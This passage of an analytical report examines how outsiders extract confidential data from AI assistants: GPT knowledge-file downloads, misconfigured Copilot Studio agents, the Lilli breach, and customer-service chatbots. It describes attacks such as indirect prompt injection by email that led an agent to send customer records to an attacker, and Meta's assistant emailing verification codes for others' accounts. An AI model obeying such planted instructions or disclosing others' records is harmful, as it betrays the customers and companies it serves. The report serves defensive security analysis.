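OpenAI allowed only a GPT's builder to download its original files. The code-running tool did not enforce this restriction, so other users could download them too.

Shen and colleagues tested 450 GPTs with knowledge files. They downloaded original files from 284 of the 296 GPTs that had the tool enabled (95.95%) and from none of the 154 that didn't. They obtained 1,177 of the 1,266 files in GPTs with the tool and none of the 587 in GPTs without it. Builders chose whether to enable the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but no such difference could plausibly explain a gap this large. With no successes in 154 tests, the true rate without the tool is very probably below 2% (1 − 0.05^(1/154) ≈ 1.9%).

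The researchers found 83,208 GPTs in the store with both knowledge files and the tool, and multiplied by a leak rate of 95.95% to estimate that about 79,838 were at risk. The estimate is rough because the sample didn't closely match the store. The tool was on in 66% of the GPTs they tested but in 54% of all GPTs with files. Even if the true leak rate were half as high, outsiders could have taken original files from about 40,000 GPTs.

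### What the files contained

Two of the researchers read 566 of the PDFs they had obtained and classified them by copyright status. They judged 163 (28.8%) infringing, 365 potentially legitimate and 38 unclear. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal training material for certification exams priced at more than $2,000, and what the researchers call internal annual information forms from a listed company worth about $400 million. Many Canadian listed companies have to publish a document with that name, so the forms may be less confidential than the word "internal" suggests.

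The 28.8% figure is a lower bound on copyright infringement, not the share of files that were confidential. A pirated textbook infringes copyright, but an outsider who downloads it learns no secret, because anyone can buy the book. The researchers used strict criteria to get a lower bound, so a confidential memo with no copyright notice wouldn't have counted as infringing. Nobody has produced a similar figure for business secrets.

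In *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025) examined 8,000 popular GPTs, of which 1,331 had knowledge files. From the data sent to the browser, they recovered 3,645 complete files belonging to 618 of these GPTs (46%). The files included a clearer example of a secret, a bank's internal audit records of transactions, which should never have been in a public chatbot.

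The person who uploaded the audit records may well have worked for the bank. If so, a careless insider made the records available for a stranger to extract, so Verizon and the grid paper would probably classify the case differently. The studies don't show how many strangers took files before the researchers did.

### Telling the GPT to keep its files private

Many builders tried to protect their files with instructions. Yan and colleagues quote one who told the GPT to answer "I can not do that" whenever a user asked it to list its files or create a download link. Such an instruction can affect the model's replies, but it doesn't change what the servers send to the browser.

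Shen and colleagues found something similar in the 12 GPTs that had the code tool but whose files they could not download. Six had a technical error that stopped all downloads, including legitimate ones. The other six had instructions not to disclose files, and the model followed them. The researchers could still read file contents through the document search.

They then copied three of these successful defences into new GPTs. Each defence was tried alone and with three ordinary sets of instructions, such as one telling the GPT to act as a web developer. Every GPT held four harmless test files. The table gives the share of files the researchers could download:

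| Other instructions in the GPT | Long set of security rules | Refusal to discuss how the GPT works | Three short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First set | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Second set (web developer) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Third set (Socrates) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three defences had worked in the GPTs they came from, but two failed in most of the new ones. The long rules failed whenever the GPT had another job to do, as any realistic GPT would. Shen and colleagues think the short defence did best because it explicitly forbade downloading and copying files, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the long rules also forbade downloads. The test covered only 12 GPTs with four files each, too few to show which wording is best, but it does show that a builder can't rely on a defence copied from someone else's GPT.

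The long set of rules let nothing through when tested alone, which would have badly misled a builder who ran only that test. Plain requests were misleading in the same way in the grid experiment. Instructions are still worth including because they are easy to add and sometimes work. Turning off the code tool protects the original files much better, although a GPT that draws graphs from a spreadsheet, as the Levels.fyi one did, probably needs that tool.

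### Builder or platform?

The case for blaming builders is strongest when users downloaded files through the code tool. From mid-November 2023, OpenAI warned builders of this risk when they uploaded a file. A builder who read the warning, uploaded confidential records anyway and left the tool on had misconfigured a public chatbot in the way the grid paper describes.

But the warning left out the fact that the servers would send file titles, or sometimes whole documents, to every visitor's browser. Builders had no setting to turn this off. Shen and colleagues could only suggest workarounds, such as giving files random names or uploading meaningless text to fill up the document search before it reached the real files. Builders shouldn't have to do that, and OpenAI's check on downloads shows that it meant to keep the originals from ordinary users. The check's failure was therefore OpenAI's mistake,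 whatever the builder had uploaded.

Shen and colleagues also put their test files into bots on two other platforms. On Poe, run by the question-and-answer site Quora, a window of sources showed users the files' titles and contents. On FlowGPT, the bot refused every request for the files, and they found no leak. They tried only a few bots of their own, but the results suggest that a platform can let a chatbot consult files without revealing them.

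Shen and colleagues assign the greater responsibility to OpenAI, partly because US copyright law obliges it to remove infringing files. That reason applies to the textbooks but not to the bank's audit records, which the bank itself may have owned. For confidential files, it would be fairer to hold the builder responsible for uploading a secret to a public service, and the platform for every extraction route that the builder couldn't see or close.

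The grid paper makes an exception for misconfigured chatbots, but most of the routes to private files in the GPT Store didn't depend on a misconfiguration. A builder could configure everything as OpenAI intended and still expose the files, because the fault was in software the builder didn't control.

OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that administrators can stop staff from sharing GPTs outside the company and can retrieve conversations with GPTs for compliance checks. An ordinary builder can't see what users ask, so a freelancer whose public GPT contains a client's files can't check the conversations to find out whether a stranger has asked for them. An employer's controls also don't cover GPTs that employees build with personal accounts.

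### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI had made two relevant changes by the time of the July 2024 metadata. *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a different fault, in which all the GPTs that one person used shared storage for the code tool. The builder of a malicious GPT, in this case the outsider, could use this to steal files that a user had given to another GPT. OpenAI fixed the fault in May 2024, about six months after it was first reported. It also switched the code tool off by default in new GPTs. That helps builders who never needed the tool, but in July tens of thousands of GPTs with knowledge files still had it on.

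OpenAI acknowledged the findings of Shen and colleagues, who don't say whether it fixed the permission check. Two builders posted new concerns on OpenAI's forum in mid-2026. In *Chat-only users can open/copy Custom GPT Knowledge files in the file panel*, a builder who sold access to a GPT reports that customers could open and copy its raw files in a side panel. *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* describes opening a complete file by tapping its name in the iPhone app, but its writer had tested this only with the account that built the GPT. Neither post is good evidence of a general fault, but they do show that people were still selling GPTs built on confidential files without knowing who could open them.

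OpenAI's documentation gave builders little help and was much less clear than the 2023 warning. The August 2026 version of *Creating and editing GPTs* recommends knowledge files for handbooks, guides and "internal content", but doesn't mention whether users can obtain the files. *Sharing and publishing GPTs* distinguishes permission to chat with a GPT from permission to view its settings, and explains that public sharing allows only chatting. A builder could reasonably conclude that the public can't open the files.

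OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Its *Troubleshooting GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, and 28 February 2027 for US government-certified workspaces and customers with an approved delay. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish new GPTs, but existing ones remain usable until they are retired.

The replacement is plugins, which combine instructions and reference files with connections to other services. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can use a connected service only within that connection's permissions. OpenAI's *Skills*, a guide for developers, assigns login and permission checks to the server that supplies live data, and instructions, templates and reference material to the packaged skill. A builder can therefore keep confidential records on a server that checks each user's rights, which is safer than putting them in the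 package. One reply on the forum had similarly advised GPT builders to treat every uploaded file as public and have a separate service return only the result the user needs.

OpenAI lets eligible accounts move a GPT's published instructions and knowledge straight into a plugin, and some builders will take this easier route. Any confidential file in the GPT may then end up in the plugin too, unless the builder checks the files first.

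## Internal assistants left open to outsiders: Copilot Studio agents and McKinsey's Lilli

Strangers can talk to a custom GPT because its builder chose to publish it, but one wrong setting can open a company's internal assistant to everyone on the internet. Much of the evidence comes from Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets office workers build AI agents without writing code. By July 2024, 50,000 organisations had used it, according to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024).

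### A help-desk agent goes public

In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten misconfigurations that its security researchers find in real companies' agents. Its opening example starts with an ordinary setup. Someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent and gives it simple instructions. They connect it to a company database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other software, so the agent can look up customer information in internal tables.

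He then decides that the agent doesn't need authentication, because he has shared it only inside the company and thinks the data belongs to the employees anyway. He publishes the agent without a review, and the security team gets no alert.

He mistakenly assumes that only the people he told about the agent can use it. In Copilot Studio, the "No authentication" option lets anyone with the link chat with the agent. The software can't restrict the agent to certain colleagues without knowing who is typing, and Microsoft's documentation confirms that makers who choose this option don't have that control. A stranger with the link can send messages and read the replies, which is all the access that the grid paper's attacker needs.

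Some people turn off an agent's login for a test and forget to turn it on again, and others think it is optional. Embrace The Red's *Protect Your Copilots* describes a case in which Microsoft's login produced an error message, so the maker chose "No authentication" to get the agent working.

Microsoft adds that the help-desk agent has more than half of the ten faults, but doesn't name them. The description clearly shows only three: broad sharing, no login and an MCP tool. The rest depend on details it leaves out, such as whose login the database connection uses. The full list is:

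| Misconfiguration | How it can expose data |
|---|---|
| The maker shares the agent with the whole organisation | Employees who don't need it can question it |
| The agent requires no login | Anyone with the link can question it |
| The agent sends its own web requests | It bypasses the checks in approved connections |
| The agent can email outsiders, or addresses the AI chooses | A hidden instruction can make it send data out |
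| Nobody uses the agent or its connections any more | It may still answer, with old access rights |
| The agent uses maker credentials | Every user gets the maker's access |
| The maker typed passwords or keys into the agent | Other people can read and reuse them |
| The agent has MCP tools that nobody reviews | It can reach more than its job requires |
| The agent chooses its own actions without instructions | Users can steer it more easily |
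| The agent's owner has left the company | Nobody maintains it or switches it off |

Only the missing login directly lets a stranger start asking questions. Most of the other faults determine how much the stranger can get or how long it takes someone to notice.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent needs someone's credentials to fetch data from another service. With end-user credentials, it asks the person in the conversation to sign in and can fetch only what that person may read. With maker credentials, it logs in as the person who built it, so every user gets the builder's permissions inside the agent.

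Let *F* be the set of records that the agent's tool can request, *R*(*u*) the set that user *u* may read, and *R*(*m*) the set that the maker may read. The records within a user's reach are then

End-user credentials: *F* ∩ *R*(*u*)

Maker credentials: *F* ∩ *R*(*m*)

The second expression does not depend on the user. For an outsider, *R*(*u*) is empty, so he gets nothing through end-user credentials, but through maker credentials he gets as much as the maker's closest colleague does.

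Suppose a company has 500 employees, and only the 20 in its support team may read the customer records. One of the 20 builds the help-desk agent. Who can get the records through it depends on two settings:

| | End-user credentials | Maker credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Login required | 20 support staff | All 500 employees |
| No login | Nobody | Anyone with the link |

An agent that uses its maker's credentials and requires no login exposes the records to anyone on the internet. Bargury (2024) warned of this combination in a conference talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*. If the agent does require a login, the maker's credentials still make 480 colleagues possible attackers, but the records stay within the company. Without the maker's credentials, strangers can talk to an agent that has no login, but it can't fetch anything for them.

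One fault may also lead to the other. Microsoft tells makers not to turn off authentication if their tools require user credentials, because the tools will stop working. If a maker turns it off anyway, the agent breaks but the data stays safe. The obvious fix is to switch the tool to the maker's own credentials, which gets it working again but exposes the records.

The same documentation states that an agent without authentication can access only public information. This is true of tools that check the user's login, but not of tools that use maker credentials or of files that the maker uploads to the agent. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* notes that users can often retrieve such files without logging in, so the lack of a login requirement can be enough to expose a confidential document uploaded to the agent.

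Maker credentials have a legitimate use. An agent that runs overnight has no user to sign in, and Microsoft warns that such agents fail when a company bans maker credentials. The February 2026 guidance suggests replacing a maker's login with a user's or a system's wherever possible, and giving every connection only the rights it needs. An attacker gains much less from an account that can read only the delivery schedule than from a support manager's login.

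### Defaults and warnings, 2024 to 2026

Sources differ on Copilot Studio's original default login setting. Michael Bargury, who co-founded the security company Zenity, told Dark Reading in August 2024 that many agents made with the first release were public and required no login. His slides from the same month show that the default was by then "Teams", which limits an agent to people signed in to Microsoft's workplace chat program, but that it hadn't always been. Embrace The Red also reports that a Microsoft login was the default in its author's account, and an older version of Microsoft's *Configure user authentication in Copilot Studio* gives the same default.

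*Agentic Recon*, from Bargury's company, nevertheless dates the safer default to after his talk. His slides are better evidence because he made them at the time. Microsoft probably changed the default for new agents before he spoke and made other security improvements afterwards.

Older bots may explain some of the remaining confusion. Copilot Studio grew out of Power Virtual Agents, and "classic" chatbots still require no authentication by default, according to Microsoft's 2026 documentation. A company can therefore have new agents that require a login and old ones that are open to anyone. This would also explain why Microsoft, in its February 2026 list, attributes some missing logins to makers who didn't change the default, even though it describes a login as the recommended default.

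That list is also inconsistent about credentials. It gives end-user credentials as the default for tools, but also lists maker credentials as the default for "certain tools". Pluto Security's *Securing Copilot Studio* identifies one of these as Computer Use, which lets an agent operate a web browser. Pluto Security found that Microsoft blocks this tool on agents without a login, so people who haven't logged in can't use it with the maker's credentials.

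Microsoft has added several protections since 2024, but most of them work only if somebody acts:

| When | Protection | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | New agents require a Microsoft login by default | Nobody, unless the maker changes it |
| Early 2025 | Microsoft enforces company data policies on all agents | An administrator, who must set a policy |
| May 2025 | Companies can require a login for every agent (preview) | An administrator |
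| By February 2026 | A scan warns makers about risky settings | The maker, who may ignore it |
| August 2026 | Companies can ban maker credentials | An administrator, because the ban is off by default |

cloudscout.one's *Upcoming updates to Data Loss Prevention policy enforcement* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft notice explaining that Copilot Studio previously did not enforce companies' data policies by default. Companies had to write a policy and then switch on enforcement separately, so a company could have had a policy banning public agents while its staff went on publishing them. Microsoft now enforces the policies for every customer and no longer allows exemptions.

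Microsoft delayed the general release of the ban on maker credentials by almost ten months. Copies of its notices kept by itelio, an IT company, show a preview planned for August 2025 and a general release promised for 30 October 2025. A later notice gives the release date as 25 August 2026.

Microsoft's automatic scan covers the most relevant mistakes by warning makers before they publish an agent that has no login, uses maker credentials or is open to the whole organisation. According to the February 2026 post, the login warning ensures that the choice is intentional. But the help-desk maker turned off the login on purpose. He was wrong about who could then use the agent, and he would probably click through a warning as a formality. The warning also goes to the maker, who has already decided that the setting is harmless, rather than to the security team, which is more likely to see the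 problem.

Administrators can set a rule that is stronger than a warning at publication. A newer control, still in preview, lets them forbid agents that don't require a login in a chosen part of the company's system. Microsoft says an agent that already breaks the rule stops answering users until its maker fixes it. The rule could therefore catch old agents that nobody remembers publishing, which a warning can't do.

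### Changes that left no record

Administrators who allow public agents can watch for makers who remove an agent's login requirement, but only if the software logs the change. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of change: removing an agent's authentication, turning off its detailed conversation log, sharing it with more colleagues, and publishing it.

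Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. In November, Datadog found that changes to authentication and to the conversation log were again missing from the records. In a later retest, one of these two kinds of change appeared only some of the time. Microsoft replied in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault.

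Datadog describes how a dishonest employee with permission to edit an agent could have used the gap. The employee would remove the login, turn off the conversation log and publish the agent, then extract data by questioning it from outside the company as an anonymous visitor. Microsoft's standard record of conversations requires a signed-in user, so the questions wouldn't appear there either. Datadog showed that the records were missing, but not that anyone had exploited this.

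In that scenario, the attacker starts as an insider, but even an investigator who found traces of the conversation would see an anonymous visitor and might blame an outsider. Similarly, a company that discovers it has accidentally left an agent open to the public may be unable to tell whether the visitors were its own staff, security researchers or thieves, unless detailed logging was already on.

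### What the counts of exposed agents measure

Most of the published counts come from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and benefits when companies worry about them. Bargury gave one figure to Dark Reading in 2024. Zenity Labs (2025) published another in a press release, and *Agentic Recon* has a third. Efrat and Ben Chaim (2026), in *Total Recon*, a talk by two Zenity researchers, covered several platforms. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* counts web pages. The figures range from about 3,000 to tens of thousands, mainly because they measure different things:

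| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Reading, 2024 | Tens of thousands | Copilot Studio bots found on the web, before testing which would talk to a stranger |
| Zenity Labs, 2025 | More than 3,000 | Copilot Studio agents that can reveal their internal tools |
| Zenity Labs, *Agentic Recon* | Tens of thousands | Copilot Studio bots that exist, with or without a login |
| Efrat and Ben Chaim, 2026 | Tens of thousands, of which thousands need no login | Public agents on several platforms |
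| Zenity Labs, *Mapping* | About 5,000 | Copilot Studio demonstration pages |

Bargury called the bots in his 2024 figure "open", but he then described testing which of them he could talk to, so presumably he could not talk to all of them. The best estimate of how many agents strangers can use is therefore in the thousands. The larger totals include agents that require a login.

An agent that answers strangers may not have access to confidential information. Many companies want the public to use their bots, and *Agentic Recon* acknowledges that finding a public agent isn't in itself evidence of a vulnerability. A list of an agent's tools is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't disclose confidential data such as a customer's address.

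Zenity has published examples of actual leaks, but no counts. Its researchers found a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company in a Copilot Studio agent, and a file of personal data in an agent built with an OpenAI product. Zenity also extracted customer records, but from a replica it had built, not from any of the 3,000 agents. The examples show that public agents sometimes hold confidential files, but not what share of them do.

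Microsoft's list makes it more believable that the problem is common, because Microsoft has little reason to exaggerate the faults of agents built with its product. But the list has no numbers, and the same post promotes Microsoft's security software.

These counts aren't yet enough to calculate the exposure rate on which the grid paper's claim depends. In the earlier invented example, outsiders became the more common attackers once about 1.7% of internal assistants were open to the internet. If the 50,000 organisations that used Copilot Studio in 2024 had ten agents each, the 3,000 agents would be 0.6% of the total, and insiders would still be the more common attackers. With two agents each, the share would be 3%, and outsiders would clearly outnumber insiders. Nobody has published the real total, and some of the 3,000 were surely customer-service agents that their owners meant to be public.

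An exposed agent may also stay open to outsiders for years, for example if its maker has left the company and colleagues have forgotten it. *Agentic Recon* reports that researchers often struggle to identify an exposed agent's owner, which makes it hard to warn anyone.

### Lilli: a way in without a prompt

Lilli is an assistant the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. It searches more than 100,000 internal documents, and over 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees use it, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent a login or any inside knowledge. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that breaking in took two hours and $20 worth of computing.

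CodeWall's agent could read and change Lilli's main database without having to ask the chatbot a question. Lilli's software had more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests from other programs. Most required authentication, but 22 didn't. One of those 22 also had an old type of flaw, SQL injection, which gave the agent access to the database.

CodeWall reports that this gave access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also found 3.68 million passages from the document store that Lilli searches. The number of messages is large but believable. CodeWall says staff enter at least 500,000 prompts a month, which would add up to roughly 15 million prompts since Lilli's launch in 2023, or 30 million messages counting a reply to each.

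The flaw was easy to miss because roughly nine in ten endpoints required a login. Someone who tested only a few might have concluded that Lilli was closed to outsiders. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

### Access that was possible and access that happened

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March and reports that McKinsey closed all the unprotected endpoints the next day. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability on 11 March and said it had fixed the issue within hours. It added that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

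The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall's large totals cover everything its agent could have read, but CodeWall says it looked at only what it needed to confirm and document the flaws. Someone can count 46.5 million messages in a database without opening more than a few.

McKinsey's statement also covers only client data, not employees' data or the firm's own research. It therefore doesn't contradict CodeWall's report that its agent saw real employee identifiers and read individual employees' search histories. But a consultant's searches could reveal which client she works for, so the distinction between employee data and client data may not be clear.

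The "no evidence" finding depends on how complete the investigators' logs were. If the flaw had existed for two years, they would have needed two years of detailed logs to rule out an earlier intruder, and McKinsey doesn't say how far back they could look. CodeWall hasn't published proof of its totals either, and a dramatic story helps it find customers. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the article before publication, which makes a gross exaggeration less likely. The safest conclusion is that an outsider could have taken a huge amount of confidential material, but nobody has shown that a malicious one did.

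### Internal by purpose, not by reach

The attacker who broke into Lilli bypassed the model and reached the database, so this wasn't prompt-based knowledge extraction. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the faults "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system". A model that refused every suspicious request wouldn't have helped, nor would filters on Lilli's replies or limits on the number of questions.

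The Lilli incident therefore doesn't refute the grid paper's claim as Li and colleagues framed it. They asked who extracts data by prompting and left unauthorised access to general network security, so one can fairly say that the incident is outside the paper's scope.

But a company deciding where to keep its secrets can't divide the subject that way. Lilli shows that outsiders can reach an assistant meant for employees if any route to its data lacks a working check, including routes that no employee ever sees. The company therefore can't conclude from the paper that confidential material is safe in an internal assistant as long as the staff are trustworthy.

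The Copilot Studio cases weaken the same assumption more directly. In these cases, the outsider prompts the assistant just as an employee would, and only a setting that its maker could quickly change made the assistant internal. The grid paper makes an exception for outsiders when a company misconfigures a public chatbot. That exception needs to cover internal assistants too, because the help-desk agent was never meant to be public.

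Lilli also held a kind of secret that the grid paper doesn't cover. Its 46.5 million messages recorded what consultants had asked about strategy, finances and planned mergers, sometimes perhaps in more revealing terms than they would use in a document. Germany's BSI calls taking such material "communication extraction". Even a company that carefully chooses which files its assistant may search can build up a second confidential archive by saving the conversations, without a developer uploading them.

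CodeWall found that the database also held Lilli's system prompts, and that CodeWall's agent could have rewritten them. An outsider might have used them to make Lilli ignore its restrictions, so that an employee with an innocent question received material she wasn't supposed to see. The change wouldn't have required a new software release, and CodeWall believes it would have left no trace in the usual logs. CodeWall reports no attempt to change the prompts.

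## Customer-service agents that can reach too many records

Shops, airlines and banks usually want strangers to talk to their customer-service chatbots, so it can be reasonable for the chat window to have no login. The danger is that a chatbot may be able to fetch too many records, and the grid paper's exception for outsiders covers chatbots that can. To tell a customer where her parcel is, a chatbot needs only her order, but the easiest way for a developer to provide it is to give the chatbot access to everybody's orders.

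### A travel agent that gave out card details

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an AI travel agent that the security company's researchers built as a test. They gave the agent restrictive instructions and let it create, look up and change bookings in a file of fake customer and credit card details.

The researchers chose a lookup tool that fetches one reservation at a time, by its number, so that each user would see only one. But when they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent used the tool three times and returned the card details for all three. The tool didn't limit how often the agent could use it or whose reservations the agent could fetch.

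They also got the agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to nothing. Customers were supposed to be able to change their dates or number of guests, but the permission to edit a booking also covered the price.

Tenable sells AI security products, and its researchers designed the entire agent they attacked, including the unwise decision to keep card details where a chatbot could read them. The test is good evidence that such an agent is easy to build in Copilot Studio, but it doesn't show how many travel companies have built one.

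### An inbox that anyone could write to

Zenity's researchers also attacked their own simplified replica of a real customer-service agent. McKinsey had built the original with Copilot Studio, and Microsoft released a video about it in October 2024. Sharbat (2025) explains in *A Copilot Studio Story* that McKinsey's agent reads requests arriving in a company inbox, looks up the customer's history and emails the right consultant. Zenity's replica had a file showing which employee looked after which account, and it could read customer records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Mitchell (2025) notes in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the replica used a Salesforce test environment, so the attack exposed no real customers.

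The attacker used indirect prompt injection. His first emails got the agent to reveal the names of its files and tools, and later ones used those names to ask for the contents. He was an outsider without an employee's knowledge of the system, and he got what he needed from the agent.

According to the follow-up, *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (2025), the agent sent the attacker the whole file of account owners, which had about ten rows, and then dozens of customer records. Sharbat says the second theft took the company's entire customer database, but the email held only as many records as would fit, so an attacker would have had to keep asking to get the rest of a large database.

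The agent was meant to write to employees, so a customer who emailed it would not normally have seen its output. The attacker told it to send the message to him instead. If ordinary software had let the agent send messages only to a fixed list of employees' addresses, the records would have stayed inside the company even though the model followed the attacker's instructions.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. The attack then stopped working, but Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for malicious instructions, which a differently worded email might get past. A filter also doesn't reduce the agent's access, so the next successful email could fetch just as many records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* expresses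 instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did.

### Who chooses the customer number?

Both agents had more access rights than the people writing to them, and the model decided which records to fetch. A developer can tell such a model to check the customer's identity first. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a typical instruction for a bank, which requires the agent to check that the customer can correctly give two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. To compare the answers, the agent first calls the tools that read the customer's data, so the private details are in the model's input before the customer has proved their identity.

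Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers. Tom is customer 200, and his former partner Ruth is customer 201. He wants to know where she lives now.

In the first design, the chatbot has a tool, record(*c*), which returns the record of any customer number *c* the model supplies. The model has a written instruction to ask for two personal details before revealing anything.

In the second design, the shop's server stores Tom's customer number, *s* = 200, when he logs in, and the tool always returns record(*s*). Because the tool takes no customer number from the model, the model can retrieve only the logged-in customer's record.

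| What Tom does | Model chooses the record and checks identity | Server takes the number from the login |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about his own order | Gets his record after giving two details | Gets his record |
| Says he is Ruth but doesn't know her details | Gets Ruth's record if the model makes a mistake | Can get only his own record |
| Says he is Ruth and gives two correct details | Gets Ruth's record | Can get only his own record |
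| Asks for customers 201 to 210 | May get up to ten records | Can get only his own record |
| Asks about Ruth's order without logging in | Same chances as if he had logged in | Gets no record |
| Logs in with Ruth's stolen password | Gains nothing, because the model doesn't check logins | Gets Ruth's record |

The third row is the hardest case for the first design. Tom knows Ruth's date of birth and probably her phone number, so the model can follow its instruction perfectly and still give him her address. Even a careful reading of his messages would not reveal that he is lying.

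The second design also has a weakness because it relies on the login, but a stolen password exposes only one customer. In the first design, anyone who can talk to the chatbot could get any customer's record. If the model wrongly disclosed a record in 1% of attempts, a visitor who tried all 10,000 numbers would get about 100 records, or about ten if the model were ten times as reliable.

The agent's own login should also have limited access. SRLabs, a security research company, found a live online agent with a debugging setting left on, which exposed an access token, a kind of temporary key. It allowed access to the profile of every account in an organisation with millions of employee accounts. As with Lilli, the researchers didn't have to manipulate a model, and the damage depended on how much data the token gave access to.

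### Questions that need no login

A shop's chatbot can use public pages to answer questions about opening hours, prices, delivery areas and return rules. Customers would be annoyed if they had to log in to ask such questions, so the shop can leave the customer-record tool disconnected until someone logs in. The public part of the chatbot then can't reveal information about Ruth to Tom, whatever he types, because it has no access to any.

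Orders from people without an account are harder to protect. The shop could ask for an order number and the email address used for the purchase, and have the server check that they match before it releases anything. The server should return only what the question requires, such as a delivery date without the address, and limit the number of guesses.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested a server check of this kind on a simulated shop. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking, then ran 87 tasks with each of 13 models. The simulated customers told the truth and knew their own street. The researchers compared four versions of the lookup tool, averaging the first three over two orderings of the customers:

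| What the lookup returns | Agent changed the other customer's account | Agent revealed the other customer's details | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the server has matched the street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one customer of that name, agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the server check did not make them less useful to the shop. The partly hidden version did worse than its row suggests, because it hid the house number but left the street name visible. In nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could matter, the agent named the other customer's street, typically while asking which address was correct.

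The zeros follow from the design and hold only if customers tell the truth. Tom, who used to live with Ruth, might know the street on her account. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their check would pass anyone who knows the right detail, so a real shop needs authentication. A detail that friends and relatives know may justify releasing a delivery date, but not a full record.

Meta used an AI support assistant to help people who couldn't log in to Instagram recover their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that instructions for tricking the assistant were circulating on Telegram, and that hackers had briefly defaced the account of the Obama White House. Attackers asked the assistant to email them a verification code for someone else's account, and it did.

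*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. A later article, Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), gives a higher total, but the lower one comes from Meta's own filing with Maine's attorney general. The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta found the flaw on 31 May, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). The attacks worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password.

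Meta said that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. That is a narrow defence of a system that gave away thousands of accounts, but Meta identified the right fault. The assistant had no reliable way to verify who was typing, so the separate code should have done it.

The attackers went beyond extracting knowledge by taking over accounts, which gave them access to private messages and dates of birth. Meta said it did not know what personal information they had read. Unlike the Tenable and Zenity tests, this was a real attack by outsiders on a public assistant. Apart from the original programming mistake, they needed no help from an employee.

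### Live chatbots at DEF CON 34

Inti De Ceukelaire presented more findings on customer-service agents at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) write in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the research earned more than $50,000 in such payments in a few weekends.

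Some of the chatbots also answered email and accepted the sender's address as proof of identity. An attacker could forge a customer's address, ask about that customer's account and, in some cases, receive a copy of the reply. Another agent emailed the customer a code before changing a phone number and limited guesses at the code. But its software could treat a variation of the same email address as a new one, which gave the attacker extra guesses.

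In the case closest to Tom and Ruth, the attacker proved his own identity and still got another customer's profile. He typed an email address, which the agent copied into a request to the company's server. He had written the address so that the mail system recognised it as his but the server matched it to the victim's. The company used text from the conversation, rather than the identity it had checked, to choose which profile to fetch. The second design avoids this fault because it takes the customer number from the login, so nothing he types can change it.

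The write-up doesn't name the companies that ran the chatbots or say how many De Ceukelaire tested, and it uses invented company names in some examples. The payments suggest that companies accepted at least some of the flaws as real, but they can't show what share of customer-service chatbots have such flaws.

Two other reports concern live systems. *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag's poster at the same conference, describes a support chatbot that revealed its system prompt and internal tool descriptions to a visitor who hadn't logged in. In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published flaws in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot, including that it didn't verify conversation IDs. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* describes the company's response. Researchers who expect such an accusation may decide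 not to publish, so some flaws of this kind probably never become public.

### Will better models refuse?

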